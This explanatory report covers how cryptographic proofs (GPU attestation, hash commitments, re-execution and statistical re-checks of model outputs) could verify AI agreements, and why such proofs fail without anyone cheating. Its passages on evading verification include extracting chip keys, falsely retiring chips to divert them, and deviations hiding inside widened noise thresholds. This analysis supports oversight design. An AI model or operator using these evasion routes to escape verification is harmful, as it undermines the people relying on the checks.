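# Responding to ambiguous failures of cryptographic compliance proofs in AI oversight

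## What is a compliance proof, and what does it mean when one fails?

A compliance proof is machine-checkable evidence that a computation, a chip or an AI model met a rule. The rule might cap the size of a training run or forbid the release of a model that has not passed certain safety tests. The prover is the party that must show it complied, such as an AI company, a cloud provider or a state. The verifier is the party that checks the proof, such as a regulator, an international body or a rival state. Designers of AI oversight like these proofs because a prover can, in principle, show that it kept the rule without handing over its models, data or code.

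No AI agreement relies on these proofs so far, so the following case is invented, though its parts are real. An agreement obliges a data centre to run only approved firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) on its AI chips. Inspectors will arrive at nine in the morning. At seven the verifier's computer asks for signed reports on the state of every chip, and nearly all of them pass. For one server, which holds eight chips, the result is a failure. Four kinds of cause could produce it:

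- A hardware fault, such as a failing memory cell, corrupted a report.
- A software bug in the chip's driver, or in the verifier's own program, spoiled a report that should have passed.
- Someone tampered with a chip, or with a report on its way to the verifier. That person need not work for the operator; an intruder could leave the same trace.
- The operator broke the rule by loading unapproved firmware, and the check caught it.

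The failure alone seldom shows which of these happened. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for customers attributes a bad signature to "corruption, tampering, or a software bug" in the device. It advises them to fetch the report again and, if the problem persists, to tell NVIDIA. That is sensible for a customer who wants a working machine, but an inspector needs to know more, starting with which part of the proof failed.

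### How a chip proves what it is running

An attestation is a report, signed by a chip, of the chip's hardware configuration and the firmware and software it is running. On NVIDIA's chips, it supports confidential computing, a mode that encrypts data in use so that the owner of a machine cannot read what a customer runs on it. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, set out the company's attestation procedure in thirty steps, which can be grouped into five. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reconstructed much of the same procedure by intercepting the reports and certificates on a working H100.

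The verifier begins by sending the chip a nonce, an unpredictable random number of at least 128 bits, which the chip must include in its report. This prevents a prover from replaying an old report. NVIDIA's checking service also stores each nonce for 24 hours so it can reject a second use with the same chip. A matching nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the request went out, but not when it took its measurements. *RFC 9334* (2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF)'s general design for remote attestation, notes that a device may store values from start-up and sign them much later. The IETF draft *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) adds that a fresh nonce forces only a new signature.

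The measurements come next. Each is a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of firmware or a configuration, and changing one bit of the input changes the fingerprint completely. An H100 report contains 64 measurements and a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions.

The chip then signs the report with its attestation key. It derives this key by combining a secret fused into the silicon at the factory with measurements of its firmware. According to Nertney, NVIDIA destroys all other copies of the fused private key during manufacture.

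A signature proves little unless the verifier knows whose key made it, so the verifier checks a chain of five certificates. Each certificate authenticates the one below it, from NVIDIA's root certificate, through those for the device model and the individual device, down to the one for the attestation key. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

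The verifier examines the report's contents only after these steps. It reads the driver and firmware versions, fetches the reference values for those versions (the approved measurements, in a file with its own signature and certificates) and compares them with the report record by record. If any record differs, the verifier concludes that the chip is not in the expected state. However, Nertney's procedure includes a policy stage at which a verifier may accept mismatches it already knows about.

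The manufacturer is involved in nearly every step of verification. NVIDIA runs the services that check reports, supply reference values and show whether certificates have been revoked. The IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api* describes how anyone can query the reference values, but NVIDIA decides what goes into them. This may be convenient for a bank that rents a cloud server, but a state whose rival has jurisdiction over NVIDIA would have to take a great deal on trust.

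### Proofs about what a machine did

Attestation describes a machine's state, but many rules about AI concern the work the machine has done, so proposals for oversight add other kinds of proof.

A hash commitment locks in a record without revealing it. During a training run, the company hashes each day's log, with a random number mixed in so that nobody can guess the contents, and gives the verifier only the hash. If a question comes up months later, the company reveals the log and the random number, and the verifier hashes them again. If the hashes match, nobody has altered the log since the commitment, though it may have been false from the start. A mismatch shows only that something changed, which could be a single bit flipped on a worn disk or a deliberate rewrite of the log.

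Re-execution means checking a declared computation by running all or part of it again on trusted machines. The verifier starts from a saved intermediate state of the model, re-runs part of the work with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the declared one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed partial re-runs in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, a condition they called "a tall order". A small random sample can be enough to catch false declarations. If 1% of a very large number of declared segments are false and the verifier re-runs 300 segments chosen at random, it misses all the false ones about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Comparing the results is harder, because two honest runs can differ slightly due to nondeterminism from rounding, scheduling or hardware.

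A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show that a statement about secret data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. A company could commit to a model and later prove that this same model produced the reported answers on a certain test, without showing the model to anyone. The verifier needs neither a trusted chip nor a copy of the model. Producing the proof takes far more computing power than the computation it covers. Scher and Thiergart use "zero-knowledge" more loosely, for checks that leak no sensitive information. Their examples include a tamper-resistant processor beside the AI chip that compares the chip's memory with the declared workload.

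### Why a pass and a failure carry different weight

Two properties measure the quality of any of these proofs. A proof system is sound if a false claim rarely passes, and complete if a true claim passes. Each has an error rate:

- soundness error = P(verifier accepts | the claim is false)
- completeness error = P(verifier rejects | the claim is true and the prover followed the procedure)

The completeness error is close to what an overseer would call the false alarm rate, the probability that a check flags a prover that complied. The detection rate, the probability that a check flags a prover that broke the rule, equals one minus the soundness error only if the claim under test is the rule itself, and the claim usually covers less than the rule.

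Cryptography can make the soundness error almost arbitrarily small. To forge a signature of the type that H100 chips use, an attacker without the key would need on the order of 2¹⁹² steps by the best known methods, which is more than any computer could perform. Interactive proofs reduce the error by repetition. A cheating prover with an even chance of passing one round of questions will pass 40 independent rounds less than once in a trillion attempts.

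The same repetition can hurt an honest prover. Suppose a fault such as a dropped connection or a corrupted file spoils one honest round in a thousand. A prover that must pass all 40 rounds will then fail about 4% of the time (1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.04). Allowing a retry would remove most of those failures, because a connection that drops once will rarely drop again during the retry. It would not help with a damaged chip or a wrong reference file, which would cause a failure every time. Completeness therefore depends on hardware, software and daily operations, and changing the cipher would not fix problems with these.

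Soundness also has a serious limitation, because the physical security behind attestation is much weaker than the mathematics. The tiny error rates apply only to an attacker who does not hold the key. Anyone who extracts a key from a chip, or corrupts the factory process that installs it, can sign whatever they like, and the IETF names both dangers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that NVIDIA's closed firmware and missing specifications hinder a full outside review.

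With that caveat, a pass is strong evidence only that a genuine chip, holding a valid key, reported firmware on the approved list. It does not show what the chip computed, or whether the operator keeps other chips in another building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of computing power comply and checking that no undeclared uses exist. Attestation of known chips contributes to the first task, but it cannot rule out undeclared uses elsewhere.

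A failure is weak evidence of wrongdoing because many parts must work before a true claim can pass. In the invented data centre, the chip, the driver, the network, the certificates, the reference file and the verifier's program all had to work at seven in the morning. The failed result shows that at least one thing went wrong, which could be a violation or a fault in any of these parts.

### Invalid, mismatched, late and missing

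How much a failure reveals depends on the form it takes. The examples and the advice in this table come from NVIDIA's guide.

| Form | What the verifier has | Example | Advice to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | A report that the verifier cannot authenticate | The signature does not verify | Fetch the report again; if it fails again, tell NVIDIA |
| Mismatched | An authentic report with measurements that differ from the reference values | The chip is in a developer mode, or runs an unsupported driver | Restart in production mode with supported versions; if the mismatch remains, replace the system |
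| Late | No report by the deadline, or one whose nonce has expired | The request for the report times out | Check the driver's settings and the connection to NVIDIA |
| Missing | No report at all | The system detects no chip | Check that the chip is visible and the driver loaded |

Of these, the mismatch comes closest to being evidence of a violation, because it is an authentic record of a chip in a state that nobody approved. NVIDIA's advice on mismatches is accordingly strict. But a developer who left a debugging mode on would also cause a mismatch. An invalid report supports no conclusion about the firmware, because the verifier has no reason to believe its contents.

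The prover may not be the cause of a late or missing proof. Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service forwards reports from NVIDIA chips to NVIDIA for checking, cautions that if NVIDIA's service is slow or down, no result comes back, and the nonce may expire during the wait. It recommends that customers program their software to retry. A check can also stall when the chip's report arrives intact but the verifier cannot fetch the reference file needed to check it. To an inspector, an outage at the manufacturer would look much like a data centre failing to respond.

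An inspector needs the detailed result to tell the forms apart. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate fields for whether the nonce matched, whether the signature verified, whether each certificate was valid, expired, invalid or revoked, and whether the measurements agreed. It also defines one overall true-or-false field, which Intel recommends as the main one to check when a request covers several chips. A request can cover eight chips, so the failed server in the invented case may contain seven sound chips and one bad one, and an inspector who received only the overall field could not know. An older version of NVIDIA's format listed which measurements disagreed, with both values, but the current list of fields has no such entry. An agreement that used these reports would do well to ask for that entry to be restored.

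### What is in use and what is on paper

Attestation on data-centre chips is an ordinary commercial product. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that only Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud had confidential H100 chips in production, and that no cloud provider had the newer B100. By June 2026, Intel's documentation covered both the H100 and the B200, singly and in groups. Alibaba Cloud also documents confidential instances with NVIDIA drivers, and its example uses a Beijing region, so the technology is present in both the United States and China, the two countries an AI treaty would most need to include.

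Confidential mode slows computation modestly. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared runs on the same eight-chip B200 server with the mode on and off. With it on, speed fell by about 1 to 3% when a well-configured system answered queries, and by 10 to 13% in training. They did not time attestation itself, and their employer, Confidential.ai, works in the confidential computing market.

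Customers mostly use attestation to protect their own data. If a check fails, the customer withholds the data and tries again, which only causes a delay. The IETF's design suits this use because, by default, the party relying on a report treats the device as non-compliant until a good result arrives. If states applied the same default to each other, they would presume a breach every time there was an outage.

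A closer example of a compliance use came on November 30, 2026. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that NVIDIA will require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. They must use it to prove where their chips are, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. The software had been generally available since May as a free service for monitoring the health and integrity of chips, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The requirement is a condition NVIDIA sets for its customers in support of American export policy, and no treaty underlies it.

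Methods for verifying treaties are still only proposals. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed would need years of research and development before they could be used. Baker and colleagues, drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, described six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices that tap the network or measure quantities such as power use, and three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The human layers could offer some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until the research has made substantial progress.

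## What makes proofs fail when nobody has broken a rule?

A benign failure is a failed or missing proof from a prover that followed the rule. AI chips in commercial service fail attestation for innocent reasons, and large training runs regularly include chips that miscalculate. The longest public record of such failures comes from web certificate logs, where cryptographic commitments have sometimes broken beyond repair.

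### A repair that looked like tampering

NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, keep their data in high-bandwidth memory, which the processor reaches through several channels. When diagnostics reveal a faulty channel, NVIDIA's repair procedure can disable it permanently by programming fuses in the chip. The chip keeps working, so the owner does not have to return it, but the repair changes the physical measurements that the chip reports. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 do not accept the new measurements, so repaired chips that run them can fail attestation with a measurement mismatch. NVIDIA disclosed this in an advisory to customers and stressed that such failures come from a deliberate hardware change, not a security breach.

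During the check, the chip measured itself correctly, the signature was valid, and the comparison found a real difference, so every retry would fail. Because the error message reports only a mismatch, an inspector would have to know about the repair procedure to consider it as a cause, and would then need evidence that this chip had undergone it.

NVIDIA's remedy is a newer driver. Customers who have not yet installed it can show the advisory to their security teams. Neither step would work as easily between states. If an agreement lists the approved drivers, an operator cannot switch to a new one until the parties amend the list. A rival state also might not accept the advisory, because it comes from the manufacturer.

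### A mismatch that nobody has explained

Some attestation failures, unlike the one involving memory repair, have no known cause. *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, a March 2026 report by the Google Cloud customer lripoll96, describes H100 chips that failed attestation after their virtual machine rebooted. One failure followed a reboot on February 19, and another followed an automatic reboot on March 2, a day after a freshly started machine had passed. Further reboots did not fix the problem, but fully stopping and starting the machine did, because that releases the hardware and allocates it afresh.

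The nonce, signature, certificates and version numbers were all correct. Only firmware measurement 9 differed from its reference value, and it showed the same wrong value on both dates. lripoll96 inferred that the cause was systematic, not random corruption. It might have been harmless leftovers from an earlier session or malicious firmware that survives a reboot.

The customer had little chance of finding out which it was. lripoll96 asked what measurement 9 covers, but the report contains no answer. Nobody outside NVIDIA can look it up, because the company's reference files label the measurements with generic numbers. Google Cloud also does not let a virtual machine reset its own GPU, so the customer could not try a reset and check again. The customer knew which measurement was mismatched only because their checking tool listed it.

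One customer's report is not enough to show how common the problem is, although lripoll96 links to an earlier discussion of a mismatch at the same position. But many AI companies rent their chips, and one that had the same problem would have to tell an inspector that it did not know what had changed and could not check.

### Expired certificates, missing files and lost connections

A proof can fail for reasons unrelated to the state of the chip, such as an expired certificate. An honest operator could therefore pass one day and fail the next without changing anything on the machine. NVIDIA advises customers to move to a newer version with valid certificates if the certificate behind a reference file has expired, and to find a replacement device if the device's own certificate has expired.

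A check will also fail if the manufacturer has not published the reference values. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a prospective buyer pointed to a public complaint that NVIDIA's service had no reference file for one version of the H200's firmware. The service had a file for what seemed to be a newer version. Even an honest owner could not have passed the check with the older firmware.

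Network errors are a more ordinary cause of failure. NVIDIA's software tries to recover from them but stops trying if they persist. A chip can also become undetectable before anyone requests a report from it. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that one firmware release for Hopper servers might cause a GPU to "fall off the bus" during start-up in a certain mode, so that the rest of the machine can no longer detect it.

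Sometimes the fault is on the verifier's side. For example, NVIDIA lists an error in which the GPU's certificate chain fails to validate. This can happen because the checking software is missing its root certificate file, although an inspector who read only the error's name would suspect the GPU. In that case, reinstalling the software fixes the problem.

Neither NVIDIA nor the cloud providers appear to publish how often attestation fails, so the cases above show that these causes are real, but not how many failures each one causes. Better figures exist for faults in the computations themselves.

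### Chips that give wrong answers and raise no alarm

Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. For example, a chip might multiply two numbers, get the wrong product and continue running. If this happens during a training run, the company will declare the wrong result in good faith, and a re-run on sound hardware will contradict it. Silent corruption can also spoil a hash commitment.

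Error-correcting codes protect a chip's memory against most flipped bits, but they do not protect its arithmetic. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces lasting faults to defects that factory tests miss, weak structures that fail early in use, and wear. Factory tests let through at least ten times as many defective chips as the industry aims for, according to *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025). Cosmic rays can also flip a bit in a healthy chip, though this is rarer.

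*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 466 interruptions during 54 days of training, 419 of them unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Six were caused by silent data corruption, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). Tyagi and colleagues write that Google estimated a silent data corruption event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

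These numbers cover only the corruption that somebody noticed. Google automated the search for a later generation of models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a training system that immediately repeated any step with suspicious metrics and compared checksums from each chip to find the source of any corruption. The system repeated about 0.25% of the steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed genuine hardware corruption, which is roughly one training step in 6,700. Google does not break down the other 94% of the repeats.

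Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, continuously checked selected computations during training jobs at ByteDance. In 35 million GPU-hours (hours of running time on one chip), they found 18 incidents on 13 faulty chips, which would be about one every eight days in a cluster of 10,000 chips. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. The team could reproduce every incident on the same chip, which suggests lasting defects rather than stray radiation.

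These figures are all for training computations, so they apply fairly directly to re-execution, which would check the same kind of work. They apply less well to attestation, because signing a report uses different circuits from multiplying matrices and happens far less often.

### Faults that a health check misses

Testing the chip may not clear a company whose declared result fails a re-run, because the tests can miss a real defect. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective chips from ByteDance's clusters and reported that the usual synthetic tests miss more than 60% of such devices. Error counters, status registers, clock speeds and temperatures looked the same as on healthy chips. Many of the faults appeared only with particular operations and input values. When the team replayed the task that had raised the alarm, some chips gave a wrong result every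 time, while others did so as rarely as once in a hundred million replays.

A chip that has worked correctly so far can still become faulty. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in tests before deployment, while 40% emerged around a year into service. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the circuits' electrical resistance. An agreement that certified chips only once, at installation, would miss most of these faults.

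Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, on eight machines with known faults, and the tests caught two. This is a hard sample because all eight had passed stress tests before they entered service, but any chip in a monitored data centre would probably have passed such tests too.

The team also rebooted a chip in which the diagnostic tool had found a memory fault. The chip then passed every test, but a month later it corrupted data again and the tool reported the same fault. NVIDIA's standard advice for a failed attestation is to restart and try again. A restart could therefore turn a failure into a pass without fixing the defect, and could also erase the best evidence that the operator was innocent.

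### What planted faults do to a model

Real faults are too rare and erratic for controlled experiments, so several groups have planted their own. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU and collected about 600 million corrupted values. Around half had become zeros, and another 48% had become wrong but ordinary-looking numbers. Only 1% were infinities or the "not a number" code, the values that training software commonly looks for, so a company that relies on that check will miss almost all of the corruption.

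Tyagi and colleagues injected error patterns from a simulated H100 into 7,664 complete training runs of two small language models. Depending on the model and number format, 57% to 76% of the runs produced a model whose perplexity, a standard measure of how well it predicts text, was within 1% of the fault-free result. But the models' parameters moved steadily away from those of the fault-free run, even in some runs whose loss (the error that training tries to reduce) looked normal throughout.

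Other researchers have found the same result with different methods. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on a single GPU. Most of the flips left the loss close to normal, but the parameters shifted regardless of where in the computation the flips occurred. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* reports similar drift on machines with real defects.

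A company could train a good model on a slightly faulty chip, honestly commit to saved states that no fault-free machine can reproduce, and have no reason to suspect a problem until the verifier's re-run failed. The experiments show that this can happen but not how often, because they used small models and, in Altenbernd and colleagues' work, much higher fault rates than those of real clusters.

A company could, to some extent, screen its own training and correct errors before anyone checks. When Altenbernd and colleagues recomputed each suspicious step, the final loss returned to its fault-free level. But detectors miss some faults. The one in *TrainSDC* (2026), tested on two small models, raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps and caught 71% of the planted faults in one model and 63% in the other. It caught fewer than half of the faults that affected only ten numbers. The small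 errors that detectors miss would still be enough to make an exact comparison fail.

The verifier's machines can be faulty too. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) identifies two sources of false alarms when software verifies calculations with checksums: faults in the verifier itself and the tolerance that such checks need for ordinary rounding. If a re-run contradicts a declared result, the defective chip may be in the trusted facility rather than the company's data centre.

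### Software bugs and hardware faults look alike

The system that Lei and colleagues built repeats a computation and raises an alarm if the two results differ, much as a treaty verifier would. One of its alarms went off even though every chip was sound and nobody had tampered with anything. The training software had read invalid input and then written data outside its allotted memory, so the repeated computation no longer matched the original.

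The opposite mistake, blaming software for a hardware fault, is also common. Zheng and colleagues describe a chip that miscounted while the software was sorting data among parts of a model. The program crashed several lines later, in correct code, with a message about mismatched shapes that any engineer would read as a software bug. They say engineers in such cases often spend days or weeks looking for a bug and consider the hardware only after running out of other ideas.

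Software can also produce wrong results without crashing. *Ekka* (2026) collects 90 such silent errors from the public records of vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for running language models, and its diagnostic tool found four more that the developers confirmed. If a company answered its users with one version of such a program and a verifier re-ran the work with another, a bug fixed between the two versions could make an honest declaration look false.

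Even specialists with full access to the machines cannot always tell whether a chip is faulty. Besides the 18 confirmed incidents, Lei and colleagues recorded 21 weaker warnings from a statistical check, and they describe 20 of them. Eleven came from chips with faults the team could reproduce. Three came from different chips early in training, when unusual values are normal, and were probably false alarms. The other six came from one chip over a month. The team considered that chip highly suspicious, but existing diagnostic tools could not reproduce the fault.

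### The promise of a certificate log

AI has no long record of failed commitments with a cause assigned to each, but web security does. When a browser connects to a website, it receives a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a certain encryption key belongs to that site. A careless or compromised authority can issue a certificate to an impostor. Certificate Transparency addresses this with public logs of certificates. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested, and browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that lack receipts from enough logs.

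When a log operator accepts a certificate, it returns a signed receipt that commits it to publishing the certificate within a fixed time. It also promises that the log is append-only, so that nobody can quietly alter or remove an entry.

Hashes make the second promise checkable. The log's software hashes every certificate and combines the hashes in stages into a single root hash, forming a Merkle tree. From time to time the operator signs the current root hash together with the number of entries. Anyone can download the entries, recompute the root and compare it with the signed one. If the roots differ, or if the operator has signed two different roots for the same number of entries, the log's contents have changed, "perhaps to conceal a malicious certificate" (Andrew Ayer, *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, 2021). A company that commits to its training records would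 rely on the same mathematics.

### One flipped bit

On June 30, 2021, Ayer's monitoring program raised an alert about a log named Yeti 2022. The root hash the program had computed from the log's first 65,569,149 entries did not match the one the operator had signed. Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066, which the operator reported had "shifted one bit" before the signing. Ayer tested this explanation by flipping each bit of the correct hash in turn, and one flip produced exactly the hash in the tree. If someone had substituted another certificate, about half of the 256 bits would have changed, so a difference of one bit is strong evidence of an accident.

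The operator could not repair the log, because finding a certificate whose hash matched the damaged hash is computationally infeasible and the operator could not take back a root it had already signed and published. An earlier failure, in a log named Nimbus 2018, was easier to fix because the operator was able to correct the entries it was serving to match the signed root, as Ayer noted on the industry mailing list where he diagnosed the fault. For Yeti, an audit of the affected certificate's receipt will always fail, even though the operator did publish the certificate.

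An AI company that commits to its records could suffer the same accident. Suppose a bit flips in a training log just before the software hashes it, and the company later reveals an undamaged copy. The hashes will never match, however often the verifier repeats the check. The company's best hope would be to show, as Ayer did, that a single flipped bit accounts for the whole difference. That would be easy for a 256-bit hash but slow for a log of many gigabytes, because the company would have to rehash the log for each possible flip.

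### Twenty-three failures, one of them a compromise

By 2025, Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, had counted 23 log failures since 2016. Sixteen were fatal to the log. He assigned a root cause to each:

| Root cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Issuing receipts before adding the certificates to the log | 6 |
| Unsuitable storage, such as a general-purpose database | 6 |
| Unknown, but probably early receipts again | 4 |
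| Fragile configuration | 2 |
| Cosmic ray | 2 |
| Manual administration | 1 |
| Too few resources at the operator | 1 |
| Security compromise | 1 |

Ayer estimated that better design would have prevented between 12 and 18 of these 23 failures. In six cases, an operator had issued a receipt for a certificate that never made it into the log, which is also what a dishonest operator would do to hide a certificate. Ayer attributed such failures to software that accepted certificates faster than it could add them.

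Four failures involved inconsistent signed roots. This kind of failure looks most like deliberate deception, because an operator who wanted to show different logs to different people would have to sign conflicting roots. The cases that Ayer explains were accidents. One operator reused a log's key for a test log, another connected a test log to the live system's database, and a third botched a recovery.

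The "cosmic ray" entries are less certain than the rest. In 2021 Ayer wrote that the flipped bit in Yeti was likely due to "a hardware error or cosmic ray". A defective chip of the kind ByteDance keeps finding could leave the same trace as a cosmic ray, and either cause would be benign.

The record of certificate logs suggests that competent, well-meaning operators will break cryptographic promises repeatedly over a decade, sometimes in ways that look like fraud. Under an AI agreement, however, more than one failed proof in 23 could be malicious. The operators of certificate logs had little motive to cheat, while a state that believes an undeclared training run would give it a military advantage has a strong one. The count also covers only detected failures, so a successful deception would not appear in it.

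### Why browsers could retire a log without blaming anyone

Yeti's failure did not affect web users. Browser makers had expected logs to fail and had written their rules accordingly. As Ayer explained in 2021, Chrome and Apple broadly required two things of a certificate:

- at least one receipt from a log that is approved when the browser checks the certificate
- between two and five receipts, depending on the certificate's lifetime, from logs that were approved when they issued them.

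If a certificate has receipts from logs A and B, and A fails, the certificate still satisfies the first rule through B. It still satisfies the second because A was in good standing when it issued its receipt. The site's owner doesn't have to do anything unless B also fails, and would then need a new certificate.

A log that fails for any reason is "retired", meaning its old receipts still count towards the second rule but no longer towards the first. The hardest test came in 2020, when a log's private key was compromised. Whoever held the key could have forged receipts for certificates that were never in the log. Browser makers considered distrusting the log completely but retired it like the others. They could do this because the first rule still required a receipt from a log in good standing.

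Logs could be retired without blame because retiring one caused little disruption. Other logs could take over, the rules already provided for spare receipts, and the operator lost little. Browsers treat certificate authorities more severely. When they distrust an authority, its customers must replace every certificate it has issued, and Ayer considered the web poorly prepared for replacements on that scale.

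An AI agreement could apply the idea to individual chips. If a chip fails attestation and a retry does not help, the operator could take it out of service and install a spare without anyone having to prove why it failed. This would suit the memory repairs and the defective chips at ByteDance, where finding the cause costs far more than doing without one GPU. It would work less well for a whole data centre, which has no cheap substitute, or for a training record, which exists only once.

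A retired log is harmless because browsers no longer rely on it for current approval, but a retired chip can still compute. An operator could divert chips to a secret project by regularly and falsely reporting a few as faulty. The verifier would therefore need to take custody of retired chips or watch their destruction.

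## When a re-run gives a different result, is it noise or cheating?

Rounding can make a re-run contradict an honest declaration even when every chip and program works as designed. An overseer can either measure whether the difference is small enough for rounding to explain, or reproduce the rounding exactly so that no difference should remain. Both methods work well in tests on language models answering questions, but there is less evidence that they work for training.

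### Why the order of a sum matters

Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and then it loses the second 0.4 in the same way. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Both answers follow the machine's rules.

AI chips do the same in binary. *HAWKEYE* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. There, (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 equals 1, but 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) equals 0, because the format can't represent −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504.

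A language model performs billions of additions to produce one token (a word or part of a word). The chip splits each long sum into pieces, adds the pieces in parallel and then combines them. Anything that changes the split can change the last digits, and three things commonly do:

- **Batch size.** A server handles requests from several users at once, in a batch. The number of requests changes the shape of the matrices, and the software may then pick a different routine. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarises a 2025 finding by the company Thinking Machines Lab that this is the main reason why a model set to always choose its top-scoring token still gives varying answers.
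- **Software version.** A new release of NVIDIA's mathematics library may choose different routines for the same multiplication.
- **Chip type.** Badash and colleagues found that an A100 adds eight products to a running total and then the next eight, while the newer Hopper chips add all sixteen at once.

Badash and colleagues also report a multiplication that gives the correct answer, 0.0020, on an A100 chip but 0 on an L40S. This is puzzling, because their tests found that the two chips' adders have the same structure. The software may have contributed to the difference.

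Such differences become visible when two candidate tokens are so nearly tied that a change in the last digits reverses their order. In *MarginGate* (2026), changing only the batch size altered 0.36% to 0.59% of the tokens from a small Llama model, depending on the benchmark. After one altered token, the model continues from different text, so the rest of the answer can be entirely different. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model produced 80 distinct answers. A verifier that only compared two texts would therefore often fail honest provers.

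### Measuring how far an answer strays

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, treat the problem as a statistical test. The provider and the verifier first agree on a specification, which covers the model's weights, the number format, the sampling settings and a random seed. The test then weighs two hypotheses:

- H₀: the provider followed the specification, and all differences are benign numerical noise.
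- H₁: the provider deviated, for example by running another model or a cheaper number format.

The seed matters because language models choose tokens partly at random. Without it, a verifier could check only whether the model could plausibly have produced a text, which is true of a huge number of texts. A shared seed makes both sides draw the same random numbers, which leaves almost no freedom in the choice of tokens. In the team's experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

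The verifier does not generate a new answer. It feeds the provider's whole answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, so an early mismatch does not spoil the later comparisons. At each position the model gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ, called a logit. The verifier adds the random number gᵢ that the seed produces for that token, multiplied by the temperature T, a setting that controls how random the choice is:

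zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

The token with the highest z is the one the verifier would have chosen. The score for that position is the gap between this token and the one the provider claims to have drawn:

score = min(z_best − z_claimed, Δ_max)

If the tokens match, the score is 0. If the verifier's best token has z = 12.31 and the provider's has z = 12.30, the score is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the provider's token had z = 9.30 instead, the score would be 3.01, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The cap Δ_max keeps a few extreme values from dominating the result.

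One token is too little evidence, so the verifier averages the scores over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold τ. The verifier sets τ empirically by running the specification on trusted machines, recording the scores, and picking a value that only a chosen share of honest batches, such as 1%, would exceed.

The team tested three open models in nine configurations each, with about a million tokens per configuration. One deviation was 4-bit quantization, which saves money by storing the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 but somewhat reduces quality. The test detected it within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). Smaller deviations took more tokens to detect, because a slightly altered model still produces the same token more than 95% of the time. For example, detecting that the model's working memory was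 stored in 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

A shared seed also makes the test harder to evade. When the team adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its text was on average as probable as honestly generated text, a simpler test based on probability did little better than guessing, but DiFR still detected the deviation.

### The threshold depends on which machines count as honest

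These results depend on which setups the calibration treats as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted both A100 and H200 machines as honest, the range of normal scores widened. This made almost no difference for the two smaller models. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score no longer reliably distinguished noise from two small deviations: a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and a simulated bug that affected 1% of tokens. Both became detectable again, within a few thousand tokens, when the provider and the verifier used the same chips and software. Giving more weight to rare large gaps when combining the scores also helped.

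The team then had to decide whether to count another implementation as honest. Software from the company Hugging Face ran the same model with the same settings, but its scores deviated about as much as those from the 8-bit working memory. The team left it out of the main calibration and wrote that users must decide which differences are acceptable noise. The parties to an AI agreement would have to negotiate which differences to accept. Each chip or program they added to the approved list would spare some honest provers a false alarm, but would also widen the range in which a small deviation could go undetected.

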